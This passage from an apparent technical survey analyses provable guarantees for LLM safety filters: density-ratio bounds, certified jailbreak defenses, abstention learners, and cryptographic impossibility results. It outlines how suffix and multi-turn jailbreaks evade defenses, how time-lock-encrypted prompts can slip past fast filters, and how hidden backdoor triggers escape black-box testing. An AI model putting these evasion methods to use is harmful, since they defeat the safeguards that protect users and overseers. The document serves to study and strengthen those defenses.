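b · ln(b/r) + (1 − b) · ln((1 − b)/(1 − r)) ≤ KL(A ‖ D).

The left-hand side, usually written kl(b ‖ r), is the KL divergence between two coins with biases b and r. If r is one in a million and the divergence is limited to 5 nats, b can reach about 41%. Capping the density ratio itself at e⁵ (about 148) would limit b to about 0.015%.

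The difference arises because an average can stay low even when some values are extreme. The attacker can send ordinary prompts 59% of the time and failing prompts the other 41%. The failing prompts are then about 410,000 times as common as under D, a log ratio of 12.9 nats, but the ordinary prompts bring the average down to 5 nats.

One can also cap the average density ratio over the attacker's prompts, rather than the average of its logarithm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, b is then at most the square root of the product of r and the average density ratio. The table compares the three restrictions.

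| Failure rate under D | Largest ratio at most e⁵ | Average ratio at most e⁵ | Average log ratio at most 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.5% | 12% | 62% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.015% | 1.2% | 41% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000015% | 0.04% | 27% |

Under the KL limit, making the model safer does little to limit the attacker's success rate. A developer would need an r of about 10⁻²²⁰ to hold it to 1%.

Block and Polyanskiy reach the same ranking by counting draws. Someone who knows only A's KL divergence from D may need about exp(KL/η) draws from D to imitate A to within a total variation of η. For 5 nats and η = 0.1, that is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹ draws. They study these weaker restrictions because the density ratio is often unbounded, or its maximum is too large to be useful.

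### Attackers who choose a new distribution every round

Smoothed online learning is the study of capped attackers. It grew out of smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng introduced to explain why some algorithms run quickly in practice even though contrived inputs can make them extremely slow. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) lets an adversary choose a new input distribution in every round, after seeing all earlier inputs and the learner's decisions. The only restriction is that each distribution's density can be at most 1/σ times the uniform density, so σ is 1/C. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) allows any base distribution in place of the uniform one. At σ = 1 the inputs are i.i.d., and as σ approaches zero the adversary becomes unrestricted.

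If the model never changes, this attacker gains little by adapting. The cap applies in every round, whatever happened earlier, so the expected number of failures in T rounds is at most T · C · r. The hard case is a learner that keeps updating, because the attacker can then choose inputs based on the learner's current state.

Haghtalab and colleagues solve this with a coupling, a way of generating two random processes together. In the simplest version, the adversary picks a set that contains a share σ of all inputs and draws evenly from it. One can produce the same draw by first drawing k inputs from the base distribution and then choosing at random among those that land in the set. This fails only if none of them does, which has probability (1 − σ)^k. Over T rounds, all the adversary's inputs are therefore among kT i.i.d. draws with probability at least

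1 − T · (1 − σ)^k.

For C = 1,000 and 10,000 rounds, k = 14,000 makes this more than 99%. A bad event that happens only when too many inputs fall in a small region is at least as likely with the 140 million i.i.d. draws as with the adversary's 10,000 inputs, and ordinary statistics can bound its probability for i.i.d. draws.

The resulting guarantee bounds regret, which is the learner's total number of mistakes minus that of the best single rule in a given class. The bound grows roughly as √(T · d · ln(TC/d)), where d is the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way.

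Without the cap, even very simple classes can be impossible to learn. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer depends on whether it exceeds an unknown cutoff. An unrestricted adversary can always pick the midpoint of the interval where the cutoff may still lie and make the learner wrong every time. After 20 rounds that interval is about a millionth wide, and an adversary with C = 1,000 could pick a point inside it with a probability of at most 0.1%.

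The cap C appears only inside a logarithm, so increasing it a thousandfold adds little regret. The increase can matter much more when the algorithm must be computationally efficient. Block and colleagues give efficient algorithms whose regret grows with √C, and they prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable for a broad family of efficient methods. At C = 10⁶, ln C is about 14 and √C is 1,000.

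Liu and Roy (2026), in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, come closest to the language-model setting. Their loss is log loss, and the learner does not know the base distribution, just as nobody knows D. They assume that the true distribution of replies belongs to a known class Q and that the learner sees a true reply after every prompt. Regret is then the total KL divergence on the adversary's prompts, and for a finite class it is at most about

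√( T · C · ln|Q| ),

up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that ignorance of the base distribution has an unavoidable price for some classes, since *Smoothed Analysis of Sequential Probability Assignment* (2023) gives faster rates when the learner knows it.

For a large model, this guarantee becomes useful only after a very large number of prompts. Suppose Q contains every setting of 7 billion weights at 2 bits each, so that ln|Q| is about 10¹⁰. With C = 1,000, the bound on the average KL divergence per prompt falls below one nat only after about 10¹³ prompts. A service with a billion prompts a day would take about 27 years to receive that many, and someone would have to supply a true reply to each one.

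### Who enforces the cap?

A public text box does not limit the density ratio. Someone who pastes in a suffix whose probability under D is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ produces a density ratio of 10¹⁰⁰. Rate limits restrict how many prompts a person can try, but not their content.

The usual motivation for capping the density ratio is that an adversary cannot target a single point if noise slightly perturbs every input. Block and Polyanskiy point out that in many high-dimensional settings the resulting ratio is still too large to be meaningful. Text is one of these settings. If an interface replaced each token with a random one 10% of the time, a 20-token suffix would still arrive intact in 12% of attempts, and its density ratio would be about 10⁹⁹.

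A service could also limit C by accepting only prompts that are fairly probable under D. But ordinary 20-token sentences each have a probability of around 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so a rule that admits them guarantees only that C is below about 2.5 × 10¹⁷. For the bound to be useful, r would have to be smaller than anyone could measure.

The cap describes changes in ordinary demand much better. If tax questions rise from 1% to 20% of all prompts in the spring and people phrase them as before, C is 20, and a failure rate of 0.01% becomes at most 0.2%. For an attacker who types freely, a guarantee needs to restrict what the attacker can do to a prompt instead of how often prompts occur.

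### Every small edit of an average prompt

Researchers first studied restricted edits for images, where changes too small to see can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Let U(x) be the set of all versions of x that the attacker can produce, including x itself. The robust risk of a model h is

average over x from D of [ the largest loss(h, z) for any z in U(x) ].

The prompt x still comes from D, but the model must do well on every allowed edit of it. The average over prompts therefore contains a "for every edit" condition that ordinary bounds don't have.

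In the thesis *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, which builds on work with Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro, Montasser (2023) asks when a learner can make this risk small. Any class with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, but some only "improperly", meaning the learner must return a rule from outside the class, such as a vote among several of its members. The standard method of choosing the rule with the lowest training error is no longer enough, because judging each rule by its worst case over U(x) can make a simple class very complicated.

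For a finished model, the hard part of estimating the robust failure rate is computing the worst case over U(x) for each test prompt. If this could be done for 10,000 prompts, Hoeffding's inequality would give the rate to within about 1.2 percentage points, as it did for ordinary tests. But with a vocabulary of 100,000, a 20-token prompt has about two million versions that differ in one token and nearly two trillion that differ in two, so a practical certificate has to cover all of them without trying each one.

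Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, describe two published defenses that do this under stated conditions. The simpler one, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels text harmful or harmless:

1. The filter reads the whole prompt.
2. It reads the prompt again without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens.
3. The system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

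If an attacker appends up to d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions the system checks is the original request. The system therefore catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the plain request. For harmful requests from a fixed distribution, the detection rate under the worst such suffix is at least the filter's rate on the plain requests. The original work reported certified rates of 92% and 99% for two filters. No suffix of up to d tokens can push detection below these rates, even if the attacker knows everything about the filter and can search for as long as they like.

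This guarantee requires more computation and causes more false alarms. With d = 20, the filter runs 21 times. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, including shortened ones, the system may block up to 21% of harmless prompts, because a single flag is enough to block a prompt. Erasing words can also make a harmless prompt look harmful, as when a question about how to kill a frozen program loses its last two words. The filter must run far more times if the added tokens can be anywhere in the prompt. For a 100-token prompt, there are about 1,800 ways to erase one block of up to 20 tokens, but 5 × 10²⁰ ways to erase 20 scattered ones.

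### Votes over damaged copies

Randomized smoothing replaces the exhaustive list with a random sample. SmoothLLM, the other defense, makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's replies are jailbroken. The defense succeeds when the changes disrupt the attack in at least half the copies. If each copy has probability a of disrupting the attack, a defense with ten copies succeeds 95% of the time for a = 0.7, but only 15% of the time for a = 0.3.

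The guarantee assumes that changing some small number of characters in the suffix makes the attack fail. Whether this assumption holds depends on the suffix, so an attacker can search for one that still works after more changes.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) aims for a certificate without that assumption. Its system leaves the developer's template intact and hides a random selection of the user's tokens from the model. It repeats this many times and refuses or complies according to the majority of the model's responses. Since models handle prompts with hidden tokens badly, the team first trains the model on them.

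Suppose that the system keeps a share s of the user's tokens and the attacker replaces r of them. A random selection misses every replaced token with probability

ρ ≈ (1 − s)^r.

In that case the model sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. The attacker can therefore change at most a share 1 − ρ of the votes. If the model refuses in a share p of the copies of the original prompt, the majority is safe as long as

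p − (1 − ρ) > 1/2.

Since p is at most 1, this requires ρ to exceed 1/2.

The proof by Cheng and colleagues leads to this condition, but their printed theorem requires only p > 1 − ρ, which is not sufficient. At their recommended setting, the system keeps 70% of the tokens, so a single replaced token appears in 70% of the copies. A model that complied whenever that token appeared would therefore comply in most of them. Without further assumptions, no certificate can cover even one edit at that setting, although the paper reports an average of 14.6. Even the printed condition could certify at most seven edits there with the 100,000 copies the team used.

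The table compares the number of edits the proof can support with the median the paper reports. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

| Tokens kept | Edits the proof can certify, at most | Median edits reported | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 28 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 1 | 21 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 0 | 8 | 67.9% |

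A valid certificate for six edits would thus leave the model barely better than guessing. The method may still be a good defense in practice. On Llama 3 8B with 70% of the tokens kept, it cut the success rate of optimized suffixes from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this result does not bound the success rate of other attacks.

### Rewording leaves the edit set

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of how six defenses handle attacks that do not have the form the defenses assume. They tested the defenses on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 fluent jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, that rely on role-play, invented scenarios or rewording. None of the jailbreaks contains a short string whose removal would stop it from working. The attackers did not adapt to the defenses.

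| Defense | Average success rate of the attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% |
| Vote over reworded copies | 16.0% |
| Vote over copies with masked and restored words | 10.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% |

The choice of model affected compliance far more than the choice of defense did. Without any defense, four of the models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56.

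Small differences in the table mean little. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, so it cannot make a model comply more often, yet DeepSeek-R1's compliance rate rose from 0 to 11% with it. Chance or labelling errors evidently move a single model's rate by several points. Pratap and colleagues also report that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe, raising its rate from 24 to 38%. The effect might be real, but in 30 such comparisons we would expect about one equally striking result by chance.

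With erase-and-check, the success rate was 13.16% whether the system erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, and the filter gave all shortened versions of each prompt the same label. A typical role-play prompt is still a role-play prompt without its last 198 tokens. The theorem remains true, but it requires one of the erased versions to be the plain harmful request, and none of them is.

A sixth defense monitors whole conversations and adds up evidence of harm across turns. Its decision rule is provably the fastest at detecting a change if the scores drift upwards once an attack begins. When attackers split a request over four harmless-looking turns, the scores did not drift upwards. The attacks succeeded in 42% of 6,000 conversations, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 12% of the successful attacks. It also raised an alarm in 15% of the conversations where no attack succeeded.

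An edit set large enough to contain the rewordings would also contain many harmless questions. Rewording a 20-token request may change 15 of its tokens, and about 10⁷⁹ strings lie within 15 replacements of the original. A certificate that the system refuses all of them would also certify that it refuses the harmless questions. The conflict can arise even with a single edit, because "arm" and "disarm" can be one token apart and call for opposite responses.

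One could instead define U(x) as all texts with the same meaning as x. The robust risk is then the right quantity, but nobody has a procedure that checks every such text. Addepalli and colleagues sampled rewordings, which gives an average over the sampler's distribution rather than the worst case.

### Certificates for a sample of attacks

A developer can certify a failure rate for attacks drawn from a stated distribution instead of covering every edit. The safety judges in the first section had such certificates. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, obtain them without any training. They use a general-purpose model as a filter and search only for the instructions that tell it what to block. They aim to let through as many harmless texts as possible while keeping the share of attacks the filter misses below a chosen limit.

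Their simpler method writes 20 candidate instructions using separate training data, then tests each on m attacks that it has held back. If a candidate misses k of them, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the rate u at which k or fewer misses would be just improbable enough to rule out:

Pr( at most k misses in m attacks, if the true rate is u ) = β.

Splitting an overall failure probability of 10% evenly across the 20 candidates gives each β = 0.5%. A candidate that misses none of 903 attacks has a certified miss rate of at most 0.6%. A candidate can miss about 67 of the 903 (7.4%) and still be certified at a 10% limit. With 149 attacks, it can miss only 5 (3.4%), and none of the 20 candidates met that requirement.

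The second method repeatedly rewrites the instructions in response to test results. Ordinary reuse of the held-back attacks would invalidate the bound, because later candidates would be fitted to those particular attacks. The method therefore releases very little information about them. It reports whether they confirm a bound computed from the training data. If they do not, it gives a rounded estimate and counts that estimate against a limited budget. This search found certifiable instructions in all 12 prompt-injection settings tested, compared with 8 for the simpler method.

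Every certified set of instructions met its limit on fresh test data. In a further check on 50 random splits of one benchmark with a 20% limit, the search found certifiable instructions in 49 splits, and all of them met the limit. However, stricter limits blocked more harmless texts. With GPT-4o mini as the filter, the searched instructions for a 10% limit missed 2% of attacks but let through only 58% of harmless texts. At a 20% limit, they missed 11% of attacks and let through 86% of harmless texts.

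Jawad and colleagues also tested repeated attempts, trying up to 100 versions of each of 30 attacks, altered with random changes like those of Hughes and colleagues. Under the instructions certified for a 10% limit, no more than 7% of the attacks ever got through. Under instructions from two optimizers that maximize average accuracy, 80% got through, by 40 versions for the first optimizer and 100 for the second. This is encouraging, but 7% is only two of the 30 attacks, which is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%.

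The paper calls this test a diagnostic and states that the certificate does not cover it. The guarantee assumes attacks drawn i.i.d. from the calibration distribution and "does not cover adaptive adversaries". A change in the mix of attacks, the users or the underlying model can also invalidate the guarantee.

The density ratio can extend such a certificate to some changes in the mix of attacks. Suppose ten known families of attack each make up a tenth of the calibration sample, and the certified miss rate is 0.6%. An attacker who draws only from one family makes that family's prompts ten times as common, so the filter misses at most 6% of them. This cap needs no enforcement, because a family's share of the attacker's prompts cannot exceed 100%. The cap fails if the attacker keeps only the prompts within a family that work, or invents an eleventh family, which has zero probability in the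 calibration distribution and therefore an infinite density ratio.

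## Guarantees that refuse unfamiliar prompts

A cap on the density ratio cannot cover a newly invented family of attacks. A system can still have a guarantee for such inputs if it may decline to answer, which learning theorists call abstention. A system that refuses everything never fails, so a useful guarantee must also limit how often the system refuses ordinary inputs. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proved the first such guarantee for test inputs that an attacker may choose freely.

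The theorem concerns classifiers, which label each input as, for example, harmless or harmful. It assumes that a fixed rule f determines the true labels and that f belongs to a known class of rules. The class has VC dimension d, the measure of complexity introduced in the last section.

### Why the learner needs the whole batch

A classifier that must always answer cannot have a guarantee against arbitrary inputs. If the training inputs are all alike, they give no information about the labels of very different inputs. A classifier that is 99.9% accurate under D still makes some mistakes, and an attacker who finds one can raise the error rate to 100% by sending only that input.

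A classifier that can refuse inputs is still vulnerable if it settles in advance which ones it will answer, because an attacker can look for a mistake among those and repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give the learner the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides which to refuse. Many near-copies of a misclassified input stand out in the batch, even if a single copy might look ordinary.

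They illustrate this with an unknown interval on the number line, where inputs inside the interval are positive and those outside are negative. If the training sample includes some positive inputs, the only uncertain regions are the two gaps between the outermost positive inputs and the nearest negative ones. A learner that refuses in those gaps and answers everywhere else makes no errors.

A sample with only negative inputs is harder. The interval could then lie in any gap between neighbouring training inputs, and refusing in every gap would mean refusing almost every test input. The learner instead counts the test inputs in each gap, refuses in any gap that holds more than k of them, and answers "negative" elsewhere. The true interval lies inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most k errors.

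With 10,000 training inputs, 10,000 test inputs and k = 100, the error rate is at most 1%. At most 99 of the 10,001 gaps can each hold more than 100 test inputs. If those 99 gaps were of typical width, the learner would refuse about 1% of new inputs from D. An attacker who put more than 100 test inputs in each of the 99 widest gaps would raise this to about 5.6%.

### PQ learning

The general definition is called PQ learning, after the letters that the paper uses for the training and test distributions. In the notation used so far, these are D and the attacker's distribution A. The learner gets n labelled inputs from D and n unlabelled inputs from A. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it is willing to answer. For every D, every A and every f in the class, the following must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

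Pr( x is not in S, for x from D ) + Pr( x is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x), for x from A ) ≤ η.

The first term is the refusal rate on ordinary inputs, and the second is the error rate on the attacker's inputs. The definition sets no limit on refusals of the attacker's inputs, because refusing all of them may be the only safe choice if A and D do not overlap.

The density ratio still affects how often the learner refuses ordinary users whose habits change. If the learner refuses 0.1% of inputs from D, and habits change so that no input becomes more than 20 times as common, it refuses at most 2% of the new inputs. If the density ratio exceeds the reciprocal of the refusal rate, which is 1,000 here, the learner may refuse every input, but the limit on errors still holds.

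In this definition, A does not depend on the training sample. A second version of the theorem allows a stronger attacker, who sees the training data, the classifier h and the code of the learning algorithm. This attacker can replace any number of n ordinary test inputs with anything, and the learner then chooses S. The theorem limits both the error rate on the altered batch and the share of the original batch that S excludes, so the attacker cannot make the system refuse large numbers of ordinary users.

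### How Rejectron works

The algorithm that achieves this, Rejectron, has four steps:

1. Train h on the labelled sample. Since f is in the class, h can fit the sample without errors.
2. Search the class for a rule c that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a share η of the test batch, counting only test inputs not yet refused.
3. If there is such a rule, refuse every input on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 2.
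4. If there is none, stop, and use h to answer everything that remains.

The true rule f agrees with h on every training input. If h were wrong on more than a fraction η of the batch when the algorithm stopped, f would have qualified as c, and the algorithm would have continued. So h's error rate on the batch is at most η, however the attacker chose the batch.

Ordinary inputs are safe from mass refusal for a different reason. Each round removes more than a share η of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/η rounds, and a small number of rules determines S. The algorithm never refuses a training input. New inputs from D resemble the training inputs statistically, so a set this simple that contains the whole training sample is unlikely to exclude many of them. The bound on the refusal rate is roughly

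2d · log₂(2n) / (η · n).

A smaller η thus means fewer errors but more refusals. The two limits are equal at η ≈ √( 2d · log₂(2n) / n ), which, ignoring the logarithm, shrinks like √(d/n). In ordinary learning, where the test inputs also come from D, the error rate shrinks like d/n. With d = 10 and a target of 1%, ordinary learning needs 1,000 labelled inputs and PQ learning needs 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. If we include those in the formula above, PQ learning needs about 4.6 million labelled inputs and as many unlabelled ones. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes no algorithm can improve on √(d/n), and that a larger training sample cannot make up for a small test batch.

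An ordinary training procedure can carry out the search in step 2 if it is given n + 1 copies of each training input with h's label and one copy of each remaining test input with the opposite label. The rule with the fewest errors on this artificial data set is the best candidate for c. The proof requires a procedure that always finds that rule, and no one can guarantee that training a neural network will find it.

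The theorem also assumes that f is exactly right. Suppose instead that the best rule in the class has an error rate of up to ν under both distributions. Then no learner can guarantee that the error rate and the refusal rate will both stay below √(ν/8). For ν = 1%, this limit is about 3.5%.

### Handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified method on images of handwritten letters, using 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters as training data. The method trains one classifier to recognize letters and another to tell training inputs from test inputs, then refuses any input that the second classifier clearly identifies as a test input.

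Half of each test set consisted of ordinary lower-case letters. The rest of the first set was capitals. For the rest of the second, the team found one image of each letter that the trained classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies of it, each with a barely visible change to a single pixel. On both sets, a classifier with a suitable threshold made few errors and refused few ordinary letters.

They compared this with SelectiveNet, a network that learns from the training data alone when to refuse. SelectiveNet's error rate was 0.8% on the set with capitals but 76.8% on the set with copied mistakes. The result confirms that using the batch matters, although thousands of near-copies are about the easiest attack for a batch method to detect. The simplified method also lacks Rejectron's guarantee.

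### One input at a time

Most services cannot wait for a batch. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study a learner that must respond to each input as it arrives. In every round, an adversary either injects an input of its choice or lets through a fresh draw from D. The learner predicts a label or refuses, and then sees the true label, but never finds out whether the input was injected. Its error over T rounds is

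(wrong predictions on any input) + (refusals of inputs from D).

Refusing an injected input costs nothing, so the adversary gains nothing by injecting more inputs that the learner refuses.

Refusing helps in the last section's example of an unknown cutoff, where an unrestricted adversary could force a mistake in every round. A learner that refuses every input in the interval where the cutoff may still lie makes no mistakes. Ordinary inputs rarely fall in that interval once the learner has seen many of them, and over T rounds it refuses at most 2 ln T of them in expectation, or about 28 in a million rounds.

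For richer classes, an algorithm that refuses whenever the remaining rules disagree can refuse far too often. The algorithm by Goel and colleagues therefore sometimes risks a mistake to learn from it. It keeps all the rules that fit the labels so far and measures their variety by the probability that they can label k fresh draws from D in every possible way. For each new input, it computes what this probability would be if the input had each of the two labels. If both values are at least 60% of the current one, it refuses. Otherwise it predicts the label with the higher value.

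A wrong prediction then cuts the probability by at least 40%, which cannot happen many times before the algorithm moves to a smaller k. An input from D seldom leaves both values high. If the learner knows D, it makes at most d² · ln T mistakes on average and refuses at most 6d ordinary inputs. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the limits are about 1,400 mistakes and 60 refusals of ordinary inputs, however many inputs the adversary injects.

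*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improved this with an algorithm that tracks all values of k at once. In the same example, the algorithm makes at most about 480 mistakes and refuses, on average, at most two ordinary inputs.

Not knowing D makes the problem much harder, because the learner cannot tell which past inputs came from it. Goel and colleagues gave an algorithm for VC dimension 1 with an error of about √(T · ln T). The thesis *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) later corrected parts of their argument for unknown distributions. If the adversary fixes the injections in advance, Blanchard and colleagues achieve about √(d · T) mistakes and as many refusals for any class. They also prove that no algorithm can improve both numbers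 by more than a constant factor. For d = 10 and a million rounds, √(d · T) is about 3,200.

Jailbreaking is closer to the setting where the attacker adapts to the learner's decisions. For linear classifiers on inputs with p coordinates, Blanchard and colleagues bound the number of refusals in this setting by a quantity that grows with p⁵. If each text is represented by 1,000 numbers, p⁵ is 10¹⁵, so the bound would be vacuous for any realistic number of prompts.

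### From classifiers to language models

These theorems suit a filter that decides whether to pass a prompt on better than they suit the language model behind it. A filter has two possible answers, one of which is correct. A prompt to a chatbot can have thousands of good replies, and two excellent models will word almost every reply differently. If Rejectron treated every difference in wording as a disagreement, it would refuse nearly everything. One would have to define disagreement by whether a reply is harmful, which again requires a filter. (A system can also abstain on the basis of the probabilities that models give to a reply, as the next section explains.)

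The main obstacle for a filter is that nobody knows a class of rules with small VC dimension that contains the correct rule for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. A class with a VC dimension of one billion would need around 10¹³ labelled prompts to reach 1%, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Linear rules on a text representation of 1,024 numbers have a VC dimension of 1,025, so by the formula they would need about 600 million labelled prompts and as many unlabelled ones. That is a lot of labelling but not absurd. However, the theorem would also require some linear rule to label every prompt correctly, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

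The need for a batch is a smaller problem. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a service could run such a method once a day and flag suspicious inputs for inspection. A chatbot would already have replied by then, so this would help with blocking accounts and repairing the filter but would not prevent the first harm. The sequential algorithms can refuse an input before the chatbot replies, but they learn from true labels. A version by Blanchard and colleagues needs no labels for the inputs it refuses, but it still needs one for every input it answers, and an attacker who has just obtained a harmful reply will not report it.

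### Refusing atypical prompts

The perplexity filters discussed earlier also refuse unfamiliar prompts, but they measure only how probable the wording is. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) measures familiarity by meaning. Its method is trained only on safe prompts and treats large deviations from them as potential threats.

The T3 system starts from about 40,000 safe prompts in three public collections. Three existing models convert each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For a new prompt, T3 computes four features from each model. These include whether the prompt falls within the neighbourhood of any safe example and how many such neighbourhoods contain it. A statistical model fitted to the features of safe prompts then scores how unusual the new prompt's combination of features is.

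Two of the four features depend on the prompt's nearest neighbours in the test batch. When a batch contains many similar attacks, they are each other's neighbours and may have no safe examples close by. A single attack among ordinary prompts has ordinary neighbours, so it can get a less suspicious score. Results from a benchmark full of attacks may therefore not hold for a lone attacker.

The table shows the share of safe prompts that a system wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the harmful texts. For each benchmark, it lists the better of T3's two versions and the best competing method.

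| Harmful texts from | T3 | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (social media posts) | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson (social media posts) | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Civil Comments | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench | 15.8% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4% | 66.9% |
| HarmBench | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 59.0% | 71.0% |
| BeaverTails | 78.5% | 72.7% |

The results for offensive posts are excellent, but T3 would have to refuse between 45 and 79% of safe prompts to catch 95% of the texts in the last four rows. Its false alarm rate was only 4.4% against one jailbreak method that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions. No method, including T3, did much better than chance on pairs of preferred and rejected replies from Anthropic's hh-rlhf data, where even the "safe" examples contain a lot of profanity. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the approach works only if safe and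 harmful texts occupy separate regions, and they suggest combining it with methods that reason about intent.

The choice of test data also favors T3. The harmful texts came from each benchmark, while the safe ones came from the same collections of instructions that T3 was trained on. A polite social media post also differs from those instructions, so T3 might flag it as readily as a harmful one. The same doubt applies to the result that T3, trained on English, detects harmful text about equally well in more than 14 languages, because a detector that flagged everything not in English would score well on that test.

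Ganguly and colleagues prove something much weaker than a PQ guarantee. They derive the average values of the features when the new prompts come from the same distribution as the safe ones, and show that with enough samples, some averages differ if the new prompts come from another distribution. For instance, if a share α of harmful prompts lies entirely outside the region of safe ones, the average of one feature falls from 1 to 1 − α. These results describe whole distributions, and no theorem in the paper limits the share of attacks that T3 misses. An attacker can look for a harmful prompt that lies well inside the safe region. Ganguly and colleagues assume that attacks must deviate from natural language, but the rephrasings by Addepalli and colleagues were natural questions and still worked.

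### Prompts that no fast filter can recognize

A filter could fail even with unlimited training data, because recognizing an attack may take too much computation. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models no efficient prompt filter exists. For any program that generates sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is a model that a second program, about as fast as the first, can prompt into producing harmful replies. No filter that runs much faster than that model can tell the two programs' prompts apart.

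The proof relies on the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. The paper builds them from the function

r^(2^t) mod N,

where N is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as is known, has to square r and reduce the result t times in a row. The hardness assumption is that nobody without the primes can do this in far fewer sequential steps, even with many processors in parallel. A quantum computer could break this puzzle, but cryptographers have recently built others from problems on lattices that may resist quantum attacks.

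In the construction, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted text look like random bits. A program that writes innocent prompts needs random bits to choose its words, so the attacker gives it these, and the resulting prompt reads like an innocent one. The model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish these prompts from innocent ones, so it can refuse them only by refusing innocent ones equally often.

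This is consistent with the guarantee for Rejectron, which assumes that the correct rule belongs to the learner's class. Here the correct rule has to solve the puzzle, so no class of fast rules contains it.

Ball and colleagues also prove that an attacker can defeat every polynomial-time filter, including filters slower than the model, if the model cooperates. The proof needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, when the model and attacker share a secret key, but it needs public-key encryption when the model only publishes a key.

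Nobody would build such a model by accident. Ball and colleagues grant that its behavior may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. The theorem refutes the general claim that a good enough fast filter can protect any model, but it gives no reason to think that an ordinarily trained model contains a puzzle solver. The gap in computing power that the theorem relies on does exist in practice, because companies guard large models with much smaller filters. Even without cryptography, a small filter has the same weakness if it cannot decode a message that the large model can read. A developer can narrow the gap by using a filter as capable as the model, but running both takes more computing power.

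### What tests from the outside can miss

A developer might hope to find such hidden behaviour by testing the finished system. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives lower bounds on the error of any test that observes only inputs and outputs. He considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain trigger inputs. These make up a share p of the test distribution and a larger share u of the inputs in actual use. If L is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and others, then any estimate of the model's risk from m random test inputs has, in the worse of the two cases (safe or unsafe), an expected error of at least

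(u · L / 4) · (1 − p)^m.

Suppose that a model fails on every trigger and on no other input, and that triggers make up 0.1% of test inputs but half of the inputs in use. The model's true risk is then 50%, while the safe model's is zero. With 100 test inputs, any method of estimating the risk is off by at least 11 percentage points on average for one of the two models. A tester needs about 3,000 test inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger, and about 4,600 for a 99% chance.

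Testers can also choose each input based on earlier replies. To cover this case, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random, so that every new input hits one with probability p whatever the strategy. The lower bound becomes (p · L / 4) · (1 − m · p). This bound is weak because triggers scattered this way are, on average, as rare in actual use as in testing. For p = 0.1%, it is at most 0.025 percentage points.

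The construction again relies on cryptography to make triggers that are impossible to find in tests but constant in use. It assumes the existence of trapdoor one-way functions, which are hard to reverse without a secret piece of information. The model checks whether the two halves of an input match under such a function. Whoever holds the secret can produce matching inputs at will, while an efficient tester without it has a negligible chance of finding one. The theorem also requires that the tester cannot compute the function in the forward direction, because a tester who could would easily make matching inputs. It therefore does not apply to someone who can read the function out of the model's weights.

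The statistical bound for random tests assumes that the tester has no inputs from actual use. But a developer with an unlabelled batch of them, as Rejectron requires, could notice that some recognizable kind of prompt has become 500 times as common as in the tests, and refuse such prompts until someone has tested them separately.

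## Guarantees that bound the output whatever the prompt

The filters in the last section refuse based on the prompt, so they have to recognize attacks. A system can instead decide whether to send a reply by comparing the probability that the model gave it with the probability that a reference model gives it. If the system sends only replies whose two probabilities are not too far apart, it will almost never send anything that the reference model almost never writes.

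This is again a density ratio, but over replies instead of prompts. A developer can enforce a cap on this ratio because they run both models, which is not possible for the prompts people type.

### Staying close to a model without access

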